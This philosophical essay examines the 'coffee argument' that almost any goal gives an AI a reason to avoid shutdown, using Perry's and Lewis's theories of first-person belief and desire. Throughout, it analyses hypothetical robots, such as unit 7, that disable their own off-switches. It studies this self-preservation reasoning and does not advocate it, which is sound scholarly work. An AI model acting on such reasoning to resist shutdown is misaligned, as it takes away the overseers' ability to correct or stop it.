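# Does the instrumental argument for AI self-preservation need a desire to survive, or only a belief about oneself?

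## The coffee argument and the question it leaves open

The coffee argument, from the field of AI safety, concludes that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The name comes from a line in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019): "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Russell was responding to Alan Turing's speculation that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. If the coffee argument is right, a capable enough machine has a reason to prevent people from turning it off.

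People who present the argument usually stress that it assumes little about the machine's psychology, only that it has a task, and not that it fears death or has a survival instinct. Yet every version describes a machine that foresees its own shutdown and protects itself, and it is not obvious what the machine must think or want in order to do this. It might have to want to survive. It might need only the belief that the shutdown will happen to it, or a belief about what its own actions would achieve, or no thought about itself at all. Philosophers have studied thoughts about oneself, which people express with the word "I", for decades, mostly without machines in mind.

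### The argument in steps

Russell gives the argument in a single paragraph. With the steps he leaves tacit written in, it runs:

1. The machine has a definite objective: to fetch the coffee.
2. If someone switches the machine off before the coffee arrives, the machine will fail in that objective.
3. The machine is intelligent enough to understand this.
4. The machine can do something, such as disabling its off-switch, that makes a shutdown less likely.
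5. The machine chooses the actions that it expects to achieve its objective.
6. Therefore the machine has a reason to disable its off-switch.
7. The same reasoning goes through for almost any other objective.

Russell's other examples are curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi. The premise about choosing actions comes from his definition of machine intelligence as the extent to which a machine's actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. His conclusion is stronger than line 6, because he calls disabling the switch a "necessary subgoal". Calling it "a reason" is a weaker claim and easier to defend, since something else can outweigh a reason. For example, if the robot needed ten minutes to get at its switch and the coffee would go cold in that time, it might do better to deliver the coffee without disabling the switch.

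The premises about understanding and ability exclude many real machines. In *The shutdown problem*, a paper in decision theory, Elliott Thornley (2024) discusses MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and has no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends almost entirely on what people want. Thornley then imagines an agent called Robot, which knows that people could shut it down, wants to achieve some goal, and can perhaps disable its own off-switch. Whether Robot shuts down therefore also depends on what Robot wants. Readers who dislike talk of machines knowing and wanting can, Thornley suggests, say instead that Robot acts like it knows and acts like it wants. This substitute is harmless for his purposes, but less so when the question is which thoughts the machine must have, because an agent that merely acts like it has a thought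 may not have it.

Premise 2 contains one more assumption. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an entry in an online reference work on AI risk, makes it explicit by claiming that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its goals. The entry allows an exception where a weaker AI gives way to a stronger one with the same goals. A simpler case is a second robot waiting at the coffee counter. A stand-in is any agent that would carry on the task after a shutdown. With a reliable stand-in, the coffee may arrive even if the first robot is shut down.

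### Where the argument came from

Russell credits the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a harmless-sounding chess robot will resist attempts to turn it off unless its designers take special care. He called such tendencies "drives". His *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that drives are instrumental subgoals that arise in a wide variety of systems, and that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. A system can have a drive in this sense without feeling anything.

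The shortest version of the argument is in Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. It argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you will play none once you are turned off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off." Omohundro says the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, though not to "perverse" ones such as the goal of turning yourself off. He also extends the drives to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, insect hives and bacteria. A bacterium presumably has no thoughts about itself, so either a drive towards self-protection doesn't require such thoughts, or bacteria have the drive only in a looser sense than a reasoning robot would.

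The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in 2012. LessWrong Wiki summarises his instrumental convergence thesis as the claim that a few goals are useful for achieving almost all possible final goals, so advanced AIs can be expected to share them. Much of the later debate relies on his distinction between valuing survival for its own sake and valuing it instrumentally. He argued that agents that do not value their survival for its own sake would often still care about it as a way to get what they do value.

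### The exchange of 2019

The best-known dispute about the argument took place in a Facebook thread in 2019, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Facebook, had posted a *Scientific American* article in which he and Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. LeCun already held a similar view of survival in 2015, when he said in an interview that Russell quotes that AIs have no reason to have self-preservation instincts and will not have such "emotions" unless people build them in.

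Russell replied in the thread with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state, its action in each state fixes the odds of what happens next, and some outcomes carry a reward. Here the only reward comes from fetching the coffee. The model also contains a "human" who has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and a button the agent can press to switch off the human. Russell said that in the optimal solution the agent presses the button, although it has "no built-in survival instinct" and only the desire to fetch the coffee.

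LeCun first answered that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and then you can turn it off. He also argued that designers would put safeguards into the objective and keep a way of adding more, that people could still physically attack the machine, and that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win. Zador questioned whether attacking the human was the best plan, since humans retaliate, and suggested that a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation could just as well put a forcefield around its off-switch. Russell answered that pressing the button was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

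LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee is the one that bears on the machine's psychology, and it is consistent with Russell's argument. A robot that valued survival for its own sake would still value it after delivering the coffee, whereas a robot that valued survival only for the coffee's sake would stop. LeCun predicts that the robot would stop, and Russell's premises imply the same. The remark does limit the argument's practical reach, because this reason to survive lasts only as long as the task, and some tasks end, such as fetching one coffee, while others, such as calculating digits of pi, do not.

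Later in the thread, LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives, citing the lack of domination behaviour in orangutans. That may be true of animals, but in a model like Russell's a subgoal has no strength of its own. The agent will go to exactly as much trouble to avoid shutdown as the expected loss of coffee justifies.

Both men assumed that the off-switch controlled the robot doing the reasoning, and that the robot would reason accordingly. Russell built the model, so he had settled by definition which agent the human might switch off and which agent's actions the solution would select. Working out what the robot itself must believe requires some distinctions that neither man needed in the thread.

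### Some terms

A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it is mistaken if the world is different. A desire is for the world to be a certain way, and is only unsatisfied if it isn't. Someone who picks up an umbrella on the way out believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry, and it is hard to explain why they took it without both the belief and the desire.

A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something because one believes it leads to something else one wants. A man with a toothache wants the pain to end for its own sake, but he wants to see the dentist only because he believes the dentist will end the pain. If he came to believe that the dentist could not help, he would no longer want the appointment but would still want the pain to end.

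This distinction clears up some loose wording around the coffee argument. Russell writes that a machine will block its own shutdown "not because it wants to stay alive" but because it is pursuing its objective and knows it would fail if it were shut down. A few pages later he writes that the machine is going to have the emotions LeCun mentions anyway, as subgoals. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, goes further and says that an artificial superintelligence "would like to survive", even with no innate instinct for it. The three statements are consistent if the first is about a final desire to survive and the other two are about an instrumental one. There is a separate dispute over whether an instrumental desire is a real desire or only a way of describing a plan.

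A belief or desire is *de dicto* when it is about how the world is, regardless of who one happens to be. It is *de se* when it is about oneself as oneself, the kind one would naturally express with "I". Suppose an airline announces that the passenger in seat 14C has an upgrade. A woman in the departure lounge believes the announcement but hasn't looked at her boarding pass. Her belief that the passenger in 14C has an upgrade is *de dicto*. When she looks and sees 14C, she forms the *de se* belief "I have an upgrade", and only then walks to the desk. Desires divide in the same way. She could want the passenger in 14C to get the upgrade, whoever that is, because that passenger has waited longest. Wanting to get it herself is a different desire, even though she is that passenger.

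### Unit 7

Suppose an office delivery robot, unit 7, has one order, to carry a coffee from the ground-floor counter to a desk upstairs. Staff can shut it down with an off-switch, and the robot can disable the switch. Before it collects the cup, it receives a message that someone is about to shut down unit 7. According to the coffee argument, unit 7 has a reason to disable the switch. "I" might enter the robot's thinking at any of three places, or at none.

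"I" might enter through the desire, most obviously through a final desire that I go on running, which LeCun thought nobody would build in and which Russell says nobody needs to. But "I" can also enter through the task. Unit 7 might have the impersonal goal that the coffee be fetched, which anyone's action can satisfy, or the personal goal that I fetch the coffee, which only its own action can satisfy. Russell's phrase "the objective of fetching the coffee" fits both. The difference matters if a stand-in can fetch the coffee, because shutting Unit 7 down then threatens the personal goal but may not affect the impersonal one. Omohundro's chess robot has the same ambiguity. "You play no chess" sounds like a personal goal, but in the same post Omohundro says that a system should try to copy itself if that lets it play more chess, which makes sense only if the copies' games count too.

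A second possibility is the belief about the target, "I am the one who will be shut down." The message names unit 7, so a robot that did not know its own number could believe the message and still think another robot would be shut down, like the woman who has not yet looked at her boarding pass. English can report both beliefs in the same words. When Russell writes that the machine will understand that "it will fail in its objective if it is switched off", his report is equally accurate whether the machine thinks "I will fail if I am switched off" or thinks that a certain robot, identified by some name or description, will fail if that robot is switched off.

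"I" might instead enter through the belief about the means, "if I do this, the goal will be reached." A clerk upstairs could know everything about unit 7's order, its switch and the coming shutdown, and also want the coffee to arrive. That would not give the clerk a reason to start moving unit 7's arm, because the clerk does not control it. Unit 7 has to pick from the actions open to it, and picking one seems to involve thinking "I can do this." This belief is about the agent who acts. It does not settle who is about to lose power, and the goal it serves may be entirely impersonal.

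The remaining possibility is that the agent has no concept of "I" at all. Unit 7's program might hold a map of the building with a marker for one robot, compute which movements of that robot lead to delivered coffee, and send the result to the motors. If the engineers have connected the program to the motors of the robot that the marker stands for, the right robot will disable the right switch, and the program doesn't need to represent that robot as itself. The word "own" in "its own off-switch" would then be an outside observer's description of the wiring. Russell's toy problem looks like a case of this, since he specifies it using only states, actions, probabilities and a reward.

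As long as unit 7 works alone, knows its number and reads the message correctly, it can be expected to disable the switch under each of these descriptions, so its behaviour will not show which one is true. Telling them apart requires changing the case, for instance by putting a second robot at the counter or painting over the number on unit 7's casing.

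## Perry's account: the belief that makes an agent act

If someone painted over the number on unit 7's casing, the robot would still have a true belief about itself, but it would not recognise that the belief was about itself. The philosopher John Perry's best-known cases involve people in that position. In the most famous, from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry 1979), the person is Perry himself. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", which refers to a different person, place or time depending on who says it, where and when.

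### The messy shopper

Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart up the aisle on one side of a tall counter and back down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but he never caught up. Then he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped following the trail and rearranged the sack.

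Perry already believed, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he kept that belief when he realised that he was the shopper. His new belief was "I am making a mess", and acquiring it seems to explain why he stopped.

Perry tries replacing "I" with names and descriptions of himself, one by one, to test whether "I" is just a shortcut for a fuller report of his new belief.

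Perry first tries replacing "I" with his name. Suppose he says, referring to himself by name as General de Gaulle did, "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess." This explains why he looked in his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". People tend to miss this gap because they assume that a man knows his own name. Perry exposes the assumption by using the wrong name. "I came to believe that de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain his stopping just as well, provided he also believed that he was de Gaulle.

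A description has the same problem. Suppose Perry thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. He would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. He could also be wrong, if he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket. Then his belief that the bearded philosopher in Safeway was making a mess would be false, but his belief that he himself was making a mess would be true, so they cannot be the same belief.

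On another account, which leaves out names and descriptions, Perry simply came to believe something about a certain man, who was in fact John Perry, no matter how he thought of that man. To test this, Perry imagines mirrors at both ends of the counter. He sees a man with a torn sack in a mirror, doesn't recognise himself, points and says "he is making a mess." He now has a true belief about the right man, but he speeds up to catch him.

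Perry adds two more examples. A professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting knows all morning that it starts at noon, but he sits in his office at noon until he realises that it starts *now*. A hiker who has written a hiking guide knows which trail leads out of the wilderness from Gilmore Lake, but he stays where he is until he realises that the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake. Each man's desire is also about himself, since the professor wants to attend the meeting himself and the hiker wants to get out himself. The examples therefore don't show whether an "I" in the belief would be enough to make someone act without an "I" in the desire.

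They also all involve someone failing to recognise something, and people fail to recognise other people and things too. Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, recounts a parallel case from two sceptics, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in which the shopper doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent. Ninan accepts that, given this parallel, the messy shopper doesn't show anything special about "I", but he thinks another of Perry's examples does.

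### Two hikers and a bear

Perry (1977) gives the example in a few lines of *Frege on Demonstratives*. If you and I both grasp that a bear is about to attack me, I roll up in a ball and you run for help. Ninan names the hikers and spells out what each thinks.

Al and Betty are hiking when a bear starts to chase Al. Both of them know what is happening and who is who. Al wants the bear to leave, and he has a belief he would express as "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave." Other things being equal, this desire and this belief will motivate him to roll up. Betty also wants the bear to leave, and she would express her belief to Al as "If you roll up in a ball, the bear will leave." Her belief is true exactly when Al's is, but she doesn't roll up, and it would be bizarre if she did.

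The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) distinguishes arguments from ignorance, which start from something a person still has to find out, from arguments from difference, which start from two people who agree about all the relevant facts and still behave differently. The messy shopper case combines the two. The bear case is purely an argument from difference, because nobody in it is ignorant of anything relevant. That makes it a better model for the coffee argument, which concerns a robot that understands its situation correctly.

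Ninan uses the case against a traditional picture of belief, which Perry called the doctrine of propositions. On this picture, to believe something is to stand in a relation to a proposition, and a proposition can't be true for one person and false for another. Ninan also assumes that different people can generally believe the same propositions, and that we predict what people will do from general laws of the form "anyone with this belief and this desire will, other things being equal, be motivated to do that." If Al's belief is a relation to such a proposition, then Betty can have the same belief, and she already has the desire. The law that correctly predicts that Al will roll up then wrongly predicts that Betty will too.

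Giving Betty a different belief doesn't help. She might believe that the bear will leave if *Al* rolls up, or if the man in the red hat does. But she knows that she isn't Al or the man in the red hat, so neither belief will get her to roll up.

Ninan states the result in terms of two kinds of equivalence between beliefs. Two people's beliefs are truth-conditionally equivalent if, necessarily, they are either both true or both false. They are motivationally equivalent if, combined with the same other attitudes, they would motivate the two people to take the same actions. No one other than Al could have a belief that is equivalent to his in both ways. If Betty believed "If *I* roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", her belief would motivate her as Al's motivates him, but it would be about Betty, and in this story it would probably be false.

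Ordinary beliefs about the world are different. In Ninan's example, Carl wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and believes it is in Elmira, so he has a reason to go there. Diane could believe that *Samuel Clemens's* grave is in Elmira, which is true in the same circumstances because Twain was Clemens. If she also thought that Twain's grave was in Poughkeepsie, she would go there instead. So a difference in motivation can arise without any "I". But Diane could also believe that Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira, and that belief would match Carl's in both truth and motivation. Betty has no such belief available. Ninan says his arguments make this general difference between *de se* and *de dicto* beliefs plausible but do not establish it.

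### What one believes and the state one is in

Perry distinguishes what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. Everyone who has ever noticed sugar on a supermarket floor and been ready to say "I am making a mess" has been in the same belief state, and given ordinary good will, we can expect them all to look in their carts. But each of them has a belief about a different person. Perry allows that the other shoppers could also believe that John Perry was making a mess, and could be in the state that goes with the words "I am making a mess". But only he could have that belief about John Perry by being in that state.

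A person can also believe the same thing while in different belief states. Throughout the day, the professor believes the same thing about noon, that his meeting starts then. Before noon he would express his state by saying "the meeting will begin", at noon by saying "the meeting is beginning", and later by saying "the meeting has begun." Perry matches these states with preparing, moving and apologising.

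According to Perry, we need to know what state a person is in to predict their behaviour. Al and Betty believe the same thing about Al, but they act differently because they are in different states. If a bear were chasing each of them, their beliefs would be about different people, but they would be in the same state and both would roll up. What a person believes still matters for other purposes, such as judging whether the belief is true. In the 1977 paper, a man called Heimson is convinced that he is David Hume and thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", just as Hume once did. The two are in the same state, but only Hume's belief is true.

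Perry later complained that readers had turned this into a broader claim. De Ponte reports in *Demystifying the Myth* that Perry said he had never argued that indexicals are essential to explaining action in general, only in particular cases. The word "I" is part of what needs explaining, and the distinction between what one believes and how one believes it provides the explanation.

### From the bear to the robot

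The robot version needs an onlooker, like Betty, who could perform the same kind of action as the main character but has no reason to. Suppose a second robot is working on the top floor and can reach and disable its own off-switch. It cannot get to the coffee counter, so it cannot fetch the coffee in unit 7's place. It knows all about unit 7's order and the coming shutdown, and it also wants the coffee fetched.

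| | Bear case | Robot case |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the means (*de se*) | Al: "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave" | Unit 7: "If I disable the switch, the coffee will be fetched" |
| Desire (not *de se*) | The bear leaves | The coffee is fetched |
| Belief about the target (*de se*) | Al: "I am the one the bear is chasing" | Unit 7: "I am the one who will be shut down" |
| Action | Al rolls up | Unit 7 disables its switch |
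| Onlooker's belief | Betty: "If you roll up in a ball, the bear will leave" | Second robot: "If unit 7 disables the switch, the coffee will be fetched" |
| Onlooker's desire | The bear leaves | The coffee is fetched |
| Onlooker's action | Betty does not roll up | The second robot leaves its own switch alone |

If Al reported his desire by saying "I want the bear to leave", the "I" would only show whose desire it is. He wants the bear to leave, and Betty can want exactly the same thing. The goal "the coffee is fetched" is impersonal in the same way.

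Ninan gets the prediction from Al's belief together with his desire that the bear leave, wherever that desire came from. A real hiker very likely wants the bear to leave only because he wants not to be hurt, which is a desire about himself, but that doesn't change the prediction. The robot is a clearer case than the hiker because its desire for coffee can be a final desire, with no fear for itself behind it.

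On Perry's account, a *de se* belief about the means and an impersonal desire are enough to motivate unit 7 to disable its switch. It does not need to want to survive, or even to be the one who fetches the coffee. The two robots can want exactly the same thing, but they behave differently because only unit 7 can correctly think "if I disable the switch, the coffee will be fetched."

"Enough" here comes with Ninan's qualification that all else must be equal, which it is not if the agent is irrational or weak-willed, or if another action would suit the agent better. The qualification also has to exclude cases where the goal would be reached anyway. If another robot would certainly bring the coffee, it would still be true that the coffee will be fetched if unit 7 disables its switch, but disabling it would gain nothing. A belief of the form "if I do this, the goal will be reached" therefore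 gives a reason to act only if the goal is less likely to be reached without the action.

The belief about the target plays no part in the prediction about Al. Ninan mentions that Al believes a bear is chasing him, but uses only the belief about the means and the desire to predict that Al will roll up. Al's belief about the bear is presumably why he thinks rolling up would work, so it matters as evidence. But the "I" in "if I roll up" refers to Al as the one who would act, and it would be there whoever was in danger. Molyneux and Teller, in *Modeling De Se Belief*, give an example that makes this easy to see. Perry works for a lottery, sending out the winnings. He learns that a Mr Perry has won but doesn't realise that he himself is the winner, and he posts the money to Mr Perry. To do that he needs some thought like "if I post this, the winner will get the money", but not the thought "I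 am the winner."

### Whether the robot needs the word "I"

Molyneux and Teller ask how one might design an autonomous robot that behaves as though it had *de se* beliefs. They think a belief state counts as *de se* because of its role in triggering the agent's action. Philosophers, they argue, often reverse this explanation and suppose that the belief triggers action because it already has some special first-person character. The word "I" is unnecessary, since Tarzan can say "Tarzan hungry!" and mean that he himself is hungry. They quote Perry's later remark that what is needed is "the function that the first person performs."

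If they are right, both robots could store the same sentence, "if unit 7 disables the switch, the coffee will be fetched", but only unit 7 would have a *de se* belief. In unit 7 the sentence would be connected to the motors so that, given the goal, the arm moves towards the switch, while in the second robot it would just be information about another robot. Engineers could in principle check this by tracing the connections.

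The view makes *de se* beliefs less mysterious, but also easier to have. If having one only requires being wired to the right motors, even a program that steers unit 7 by a marker on a map might have one. The claim that unit 7 needs a *de se* belief would then be hard to distinguish from the claim that its controls must be connected to its own body. If a first-person belief requires more than that, the bear case doesn't show what else unit 7 must have, because Al and Betty are people who can both already think of themselves as "I".

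### What a *de se* belief has as its content

Ninan also considers the idea that every explanation of an action relies on a belief of the form "if I do this, then that will happen." He finds it interesting and "not wholly implausible", but says that nothing obvious follows from it about the contents of beliefs, meaning what people believe. He points out that every such explanation would also involve a belief with an "if" in it, and nobody would expect that fact to reveal much about the contents of conditional beliefs.

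The bear case is a more serious problem for theories of content, because it shows that the traditional assumptions cannot all be true. But there are several ways to give one up. Perry keeps propositions that are true or false for everyone and uses belief states to explain action. David Lewis instead changes the contents, so that what Al believes is a property, which Al may have and Betty may lack. Ninan leaves the choice between them open. Rudnicki, in *Saving the Traditional View of Contents from the Messy Shopper*, argues that traditional contents can explain action after all. All four can accept that Al rolls up and Betty does not, and that unit 7 would naturally express the belief it acts on as "if I disable the switch, the coffee will be fetched". They disagree about what unit 7 believes, and on Lewis's theory the answer affects its desires as well as its beliefs.

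## Lewis's account: every desire as a desire to have a property

Unit 7 may want the coffee fetched without caring which robot fetches it. On David Lewis's theory this is still a desire about itself, because unit 7 wants to inhabit a world where the coffee is fetched. Lewis thought that every desire and every belief has this form. If he is right, the coffee argument contains a *de se* desire whatever the robot's goal is, and the question of whether the argument needs one may seem settled.

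In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds (complete ways that things might have been) where it is true, and a property to be the set of possible beings that have it. Properties can be relational, so inhabiting a world where cyanoacrylate glue dissolves in acetone is a property. Either everyone in a world has this property or nobody does. According to Lewis, to believe that the glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe that property to oneself.

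Each proposition corresponds to exactly one property of this kind, so a theory of belief can use the property instead without losing anything. Using properties also lets the theory describe more beliefs, because many other properties, such as having an upgrade or being unit 7, belong to some inhabitants of a world and not to others. No proposition corresponds to these properties, but people can ascribe them to themselves, and Lewis argues that people do.

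### Two gods and a lost reader

Lewis's best-known argument concerns two gods who know which world they inhabit, and therefore know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from. If the god on the tallest mountain found out that he was the one there, he would know more than before, even though he already knew every true proposition. His new knowledge would consist in ascribing to himself a property that he has and the other god lacks.

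Knowing which world they inhabit would not tell the gods which mountain each of them is on. One might object that they are missing a proposition, because there may be a second world exactly like theirs except that the gods have changed places, and neither god knows which of the two worlds is his. Lewis grants the second world for the sake of argument and lets the gods know that they are not in it. Their own world still has two mountains, and for all either god knows, he could be on either one.

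An example of Perry's makes the same point without relying on intuitions about gods. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. In Lewis's terms, what Lingens reads narrows down which world he might be in, but he can't work out from it alone where in that world he is. Reading can still help him. The books might convince him that exactly one person is seeing what he is now seeing, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five on floor six. But he can then conclude that he is Lingens only because he already had a belief about himself that he didn't get from a book, namely that he is seeing this.

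### What the gods want

Most desires people ordinarily mention, such as wanting to be healthy or to visit Swindon, are for properties that some people in a world have and others lack. That alone doesn't show that desires about the world are not enough to account for what people want. Perhaps anyone who wants such a property also wants some proposition to be true, and the second desire explains everything the first would.

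Lewis uses the gods again to rule this out. Suppose they look over their whole world, find it very good, and want to inhabit exactly that world and no other. Their desires about which propositions are true are then as specific as they can be. But neither of them much cares which god he is. If one of them did want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a further desire, even though there is no further proposition for him to want to be true.

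Lingens has the opposite preference. He wants to find his way out, and some of the worlds he might be in contain several lost readers, only some of whom get out. If he is in one of these worlds, he can't tell which of the lost readers he is. He wants to be one of those who get out, but he neither likes nor dislikes such a world as a whole.

Lewis draws an analogy between a saintly crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, and a snob, who wants to live in a better part of town. Both want to be somewhere nice, the crusader among possible worlds and the snob in ordinary space. They would behave very differently, though the analogy may make the crusader sound self-absorbed. The snob can get what he wants by moving house, which leaves the worse part of town as it was. The crusader can't move to another possible world, so he can only try to reduce the misery in the one he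 is in. Similarly, if unit 7 wants to inhabit a world where this coffee reaches this desk, it can't satisfy that desire by moving to an office with better service.

### Quine's cat

W. V. Quine had already come close to this account of desire in his example of a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Quine first supposes that the cat wants the set of worlds in which it is on the roof and fears the set in which the dog has caught it. He then considers a world with many similar cats, dogs and roofs, where one cat is safe on a roof and another is in a dog's jaws. If nothing settles which of them is the cat in the example, this world seems to belong to both the set the cat wants and the set it fears.

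Quine's solution was to use centred worlds, each of which is a possible world with a marked point in space and time. The cat wants the centred worlds whose marked point lies inside a cat on a roof, and fears those whose marked point lies inside a cat caught by a dog. No centred world is in both sets, although the same ordinary world can appear in each with a different point marked. Quine preferred a different theory in the end, but Lewis points out that a set of centred worlds serves the same purpose as a property. The property of being on a roof, for example, corresponds to the set of all centred worlds whose marked point lies inside something on a roof. This account doesn't require the cat to have a word or a concept for himself, because the mark is part of the theorist's description of what the cat wants.

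### When a desire is irreducibly *de se*

On Lewis's theory, Russell's coffee-fetching machine has a *de se* desire. So do the second robot upstairs, which also wants the coffee fetched, and anyone who hopes that glue dissolves in acetone. We therefore can't infer from a desire's being *de se* in this broad sense whether it is a desire for coffee or for survival.

But Lewis reserves the term "irreducibly *de se*" for beliefs that place the believer somewhere within a world, rather than only specifying which world it is. His argument about the gods supports the same distinction among desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls properties that everyone in a world shares "boring" and properties that only some inhabitants have "interesting". A desire is irreducibly *de se* if it is for an interesting property, so the question about the coffee argument is whether the robot's desire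 has to be for one.

Utilities give a precise test. Lewis thought that decision theory would need very little change to fit his view, since it could assign probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds. Let *u*(*w*, *i*) be the value an agent places on being individual *i* in world *w*. The function is impersonal when it does not vary with *i*:

*u*(*w*, *i*) = *u*(*w*, *j*) for every world *w* and any two individuals *i* and *j* in it.

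A utility function is impersonal if *u*(*w*, *i*) depends only on the world, and so equals some value *v*(*w*) whichever individual *i* is. It is irreducibly *de se* if it gives different values to two inhabitants of even one world. The contented gods have an impersonal utility function, at least as far as the two of them are concerned, while Lingens has an irreducibly *de se* one.

Now suppose a stand-in is waiting at the coffee counter. The table below covers three worlds. In each cell, the first number is the utility of being unit 7 in that world and the second is the utility of being the stand-in.

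| What the robot wants | World A: unit 7 fetches the coffee; staff shut down the stand-in | World B: the stand-in fetches the coffee; staff shut down unit 7 | World C: nobody fetches the coffee; both robots keep running | Impersonal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee is fetched | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| I fetch the coffee | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | No |
| I keep running | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | No |
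| Unit 7 keeps running | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Yes |

The desires "I fetch the coffee" and "I keep running" are both irreducibly *de se*, but only the second is satisfied in world C, where the robots survive and the coffee stays on the counter. A robot can therefore have an irreducibly *de se* desire without having a final desire to survive.

The desire in the last row, that unit 7 keep running, is a desire about the world, though a robot that has it may seem to be looking after itself. The second robot could have the same desire, and so could a clerk. Unit 7 could even have it without knowing that it was unit 7, and would then want to protect a certain machine without knowing that it was that machine. The test separates desires about oneself as oneself from desires about the world. It doesn't separate selfish desires from generous ones. For example, a robot that wanted to be the one to bring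 a tired visitor her coffee would have a kind desire that was also irreducibly *de se*.

The table also shows that two agents can want the same thing, in Lewis's sense, and still compete. If both robots have the desire "I fetch the coffee", they want the same property, but they are rivals because there is only one cup to fetch. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the reverse case, in which A wants to lead and B wants to follow. They desire different properties but favour the same worlds, the ones where A leads and B follows. Two robots that both want the coffee fetched have the same desire and favour the same worlds.

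Time complicates the test slightly. Lewis argues that in some cases the subject of an attitude is a person at a moment, rather than the person over a whole life. He looks forward to finishing a year's graduate admissions and thinking "Thank goodness that's over", which expresses contentment with where he is in time. Unit 7 might similarly want to be done with its delivery, a desire that would be satisfied at ten o'clock but not at nine in the same world. That desire needn't distinguish one robot from another, so for the question of shutdown the test should compare different individuals at the same time.

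### Whether inhabiting a world means surviving in it

On Lewis's rewording, unit 7 wants to inhabit a world where the coffee is fetched. It can have what it wants only if it exists, but this doesn't give it a reason to stay in existence, because to inhabit a world is to exist at some time in it. If staff shut unit 7 down at ten and the stand-in delivers the coffee at five past, unit 7 still inhabited a world where the coffee arrived. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, notes the general point that existing at some time in a world does not require continuing to exist in it.

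Nolan's main objection to Lewis is that people can have preferences between worlds where they never exist. He would much prefer a world where his parents lived happily and never had children to one where they were tortured to death before they conceived him. He exists in neither, so a desire to inhabit the better sort of world can't explain his preference. He also thinks Lewis has misdescribed the crusader, who wants there to be no avoidable suffering. Wanting not to share a world with such suffering is a different desire, which Nolan calls "cosmic squeamishness".

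Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, defends a version of the property theory by changing the account of what it takes to satisfy a desire. A person must exist in a world to have a property *in* it, but can have the property *at* a world without existing there, as long as the world, viewed from outside, is the way the property represents it as being. Turner combines the property with the person to get a proposition, and the person has the property at a world if that proposition is true at that world. Combining anyone with the property of being such that there is world peace gives the same proposition, that there is world peace. Turner's own wish for peace is therefore satisfied at peaceful worlds where he never exists.

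Wanting the coffee fetched works in the same way. An impersonal utility function assigns a value *v*(*w*) to each world, and *v* can rank a world where the office never bought unit 7 and a trolley brings the coffee. Nolan seems to me right about the crusader, but his objection has little effect on the coffee argument, because a robot deciding whether to disable its switch already exists, and so exists at some time in every outcome it is choosing between. An ordinary shutdown stops the robot running but doesn't remove it from history. Nolan concedes that Lewis's model is adequate for some purposes, and his examples of choices where it would fail are strange ones, such as a humanitarian who hallucinates that God is offering a prize for her erasure from all existence.

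### An impersonal goal with a first-person choice

Lewis's treatment of Lingens shows what remains when a utility function is impersonal. Lingens has learned that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is on floor six at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other is on a lower floor of the Widener library, where the way out is up. Each man can go up or down, which gives four kinds of world, and Lingens could be either man in each, which gives eight cases. If both men go down, the Stanford man gets out and the Widener man doesn't. Lewis describes the good case and the bad case as about 3,000 miles apart within a single world.

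Lewis's Lingens wants to get out himself. Suppose instead that he wants as many of the two men to get out as possible and doesn't care whether he is among them. His utility function is now impersonal. A world where both men go down has a value of 1 whichever man Lingens is, because one man escapes. But he still needs a belief about himself to choose a direction, because going down will get one more person out if he is the Stanford man and leave one more person lost if he is the Widener man.

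Unit 7 can be in the same position with its coffee, because it still needs a belief about the means even if its utility function is impersonal.

### Lewis's comparison with Perry

Comparing his theory with Perry's, Lewis restates Perry's distinction between what people believe and the state they are in by giving each belief two objects. The first is a pair of an individual and a property, and the belief is true if the individual has the property. The second is a rule that assigns such a pair to whoever has the belief. When the deluded Heimson and the real Hume each think "I am Hume", they share the second object but not the first.

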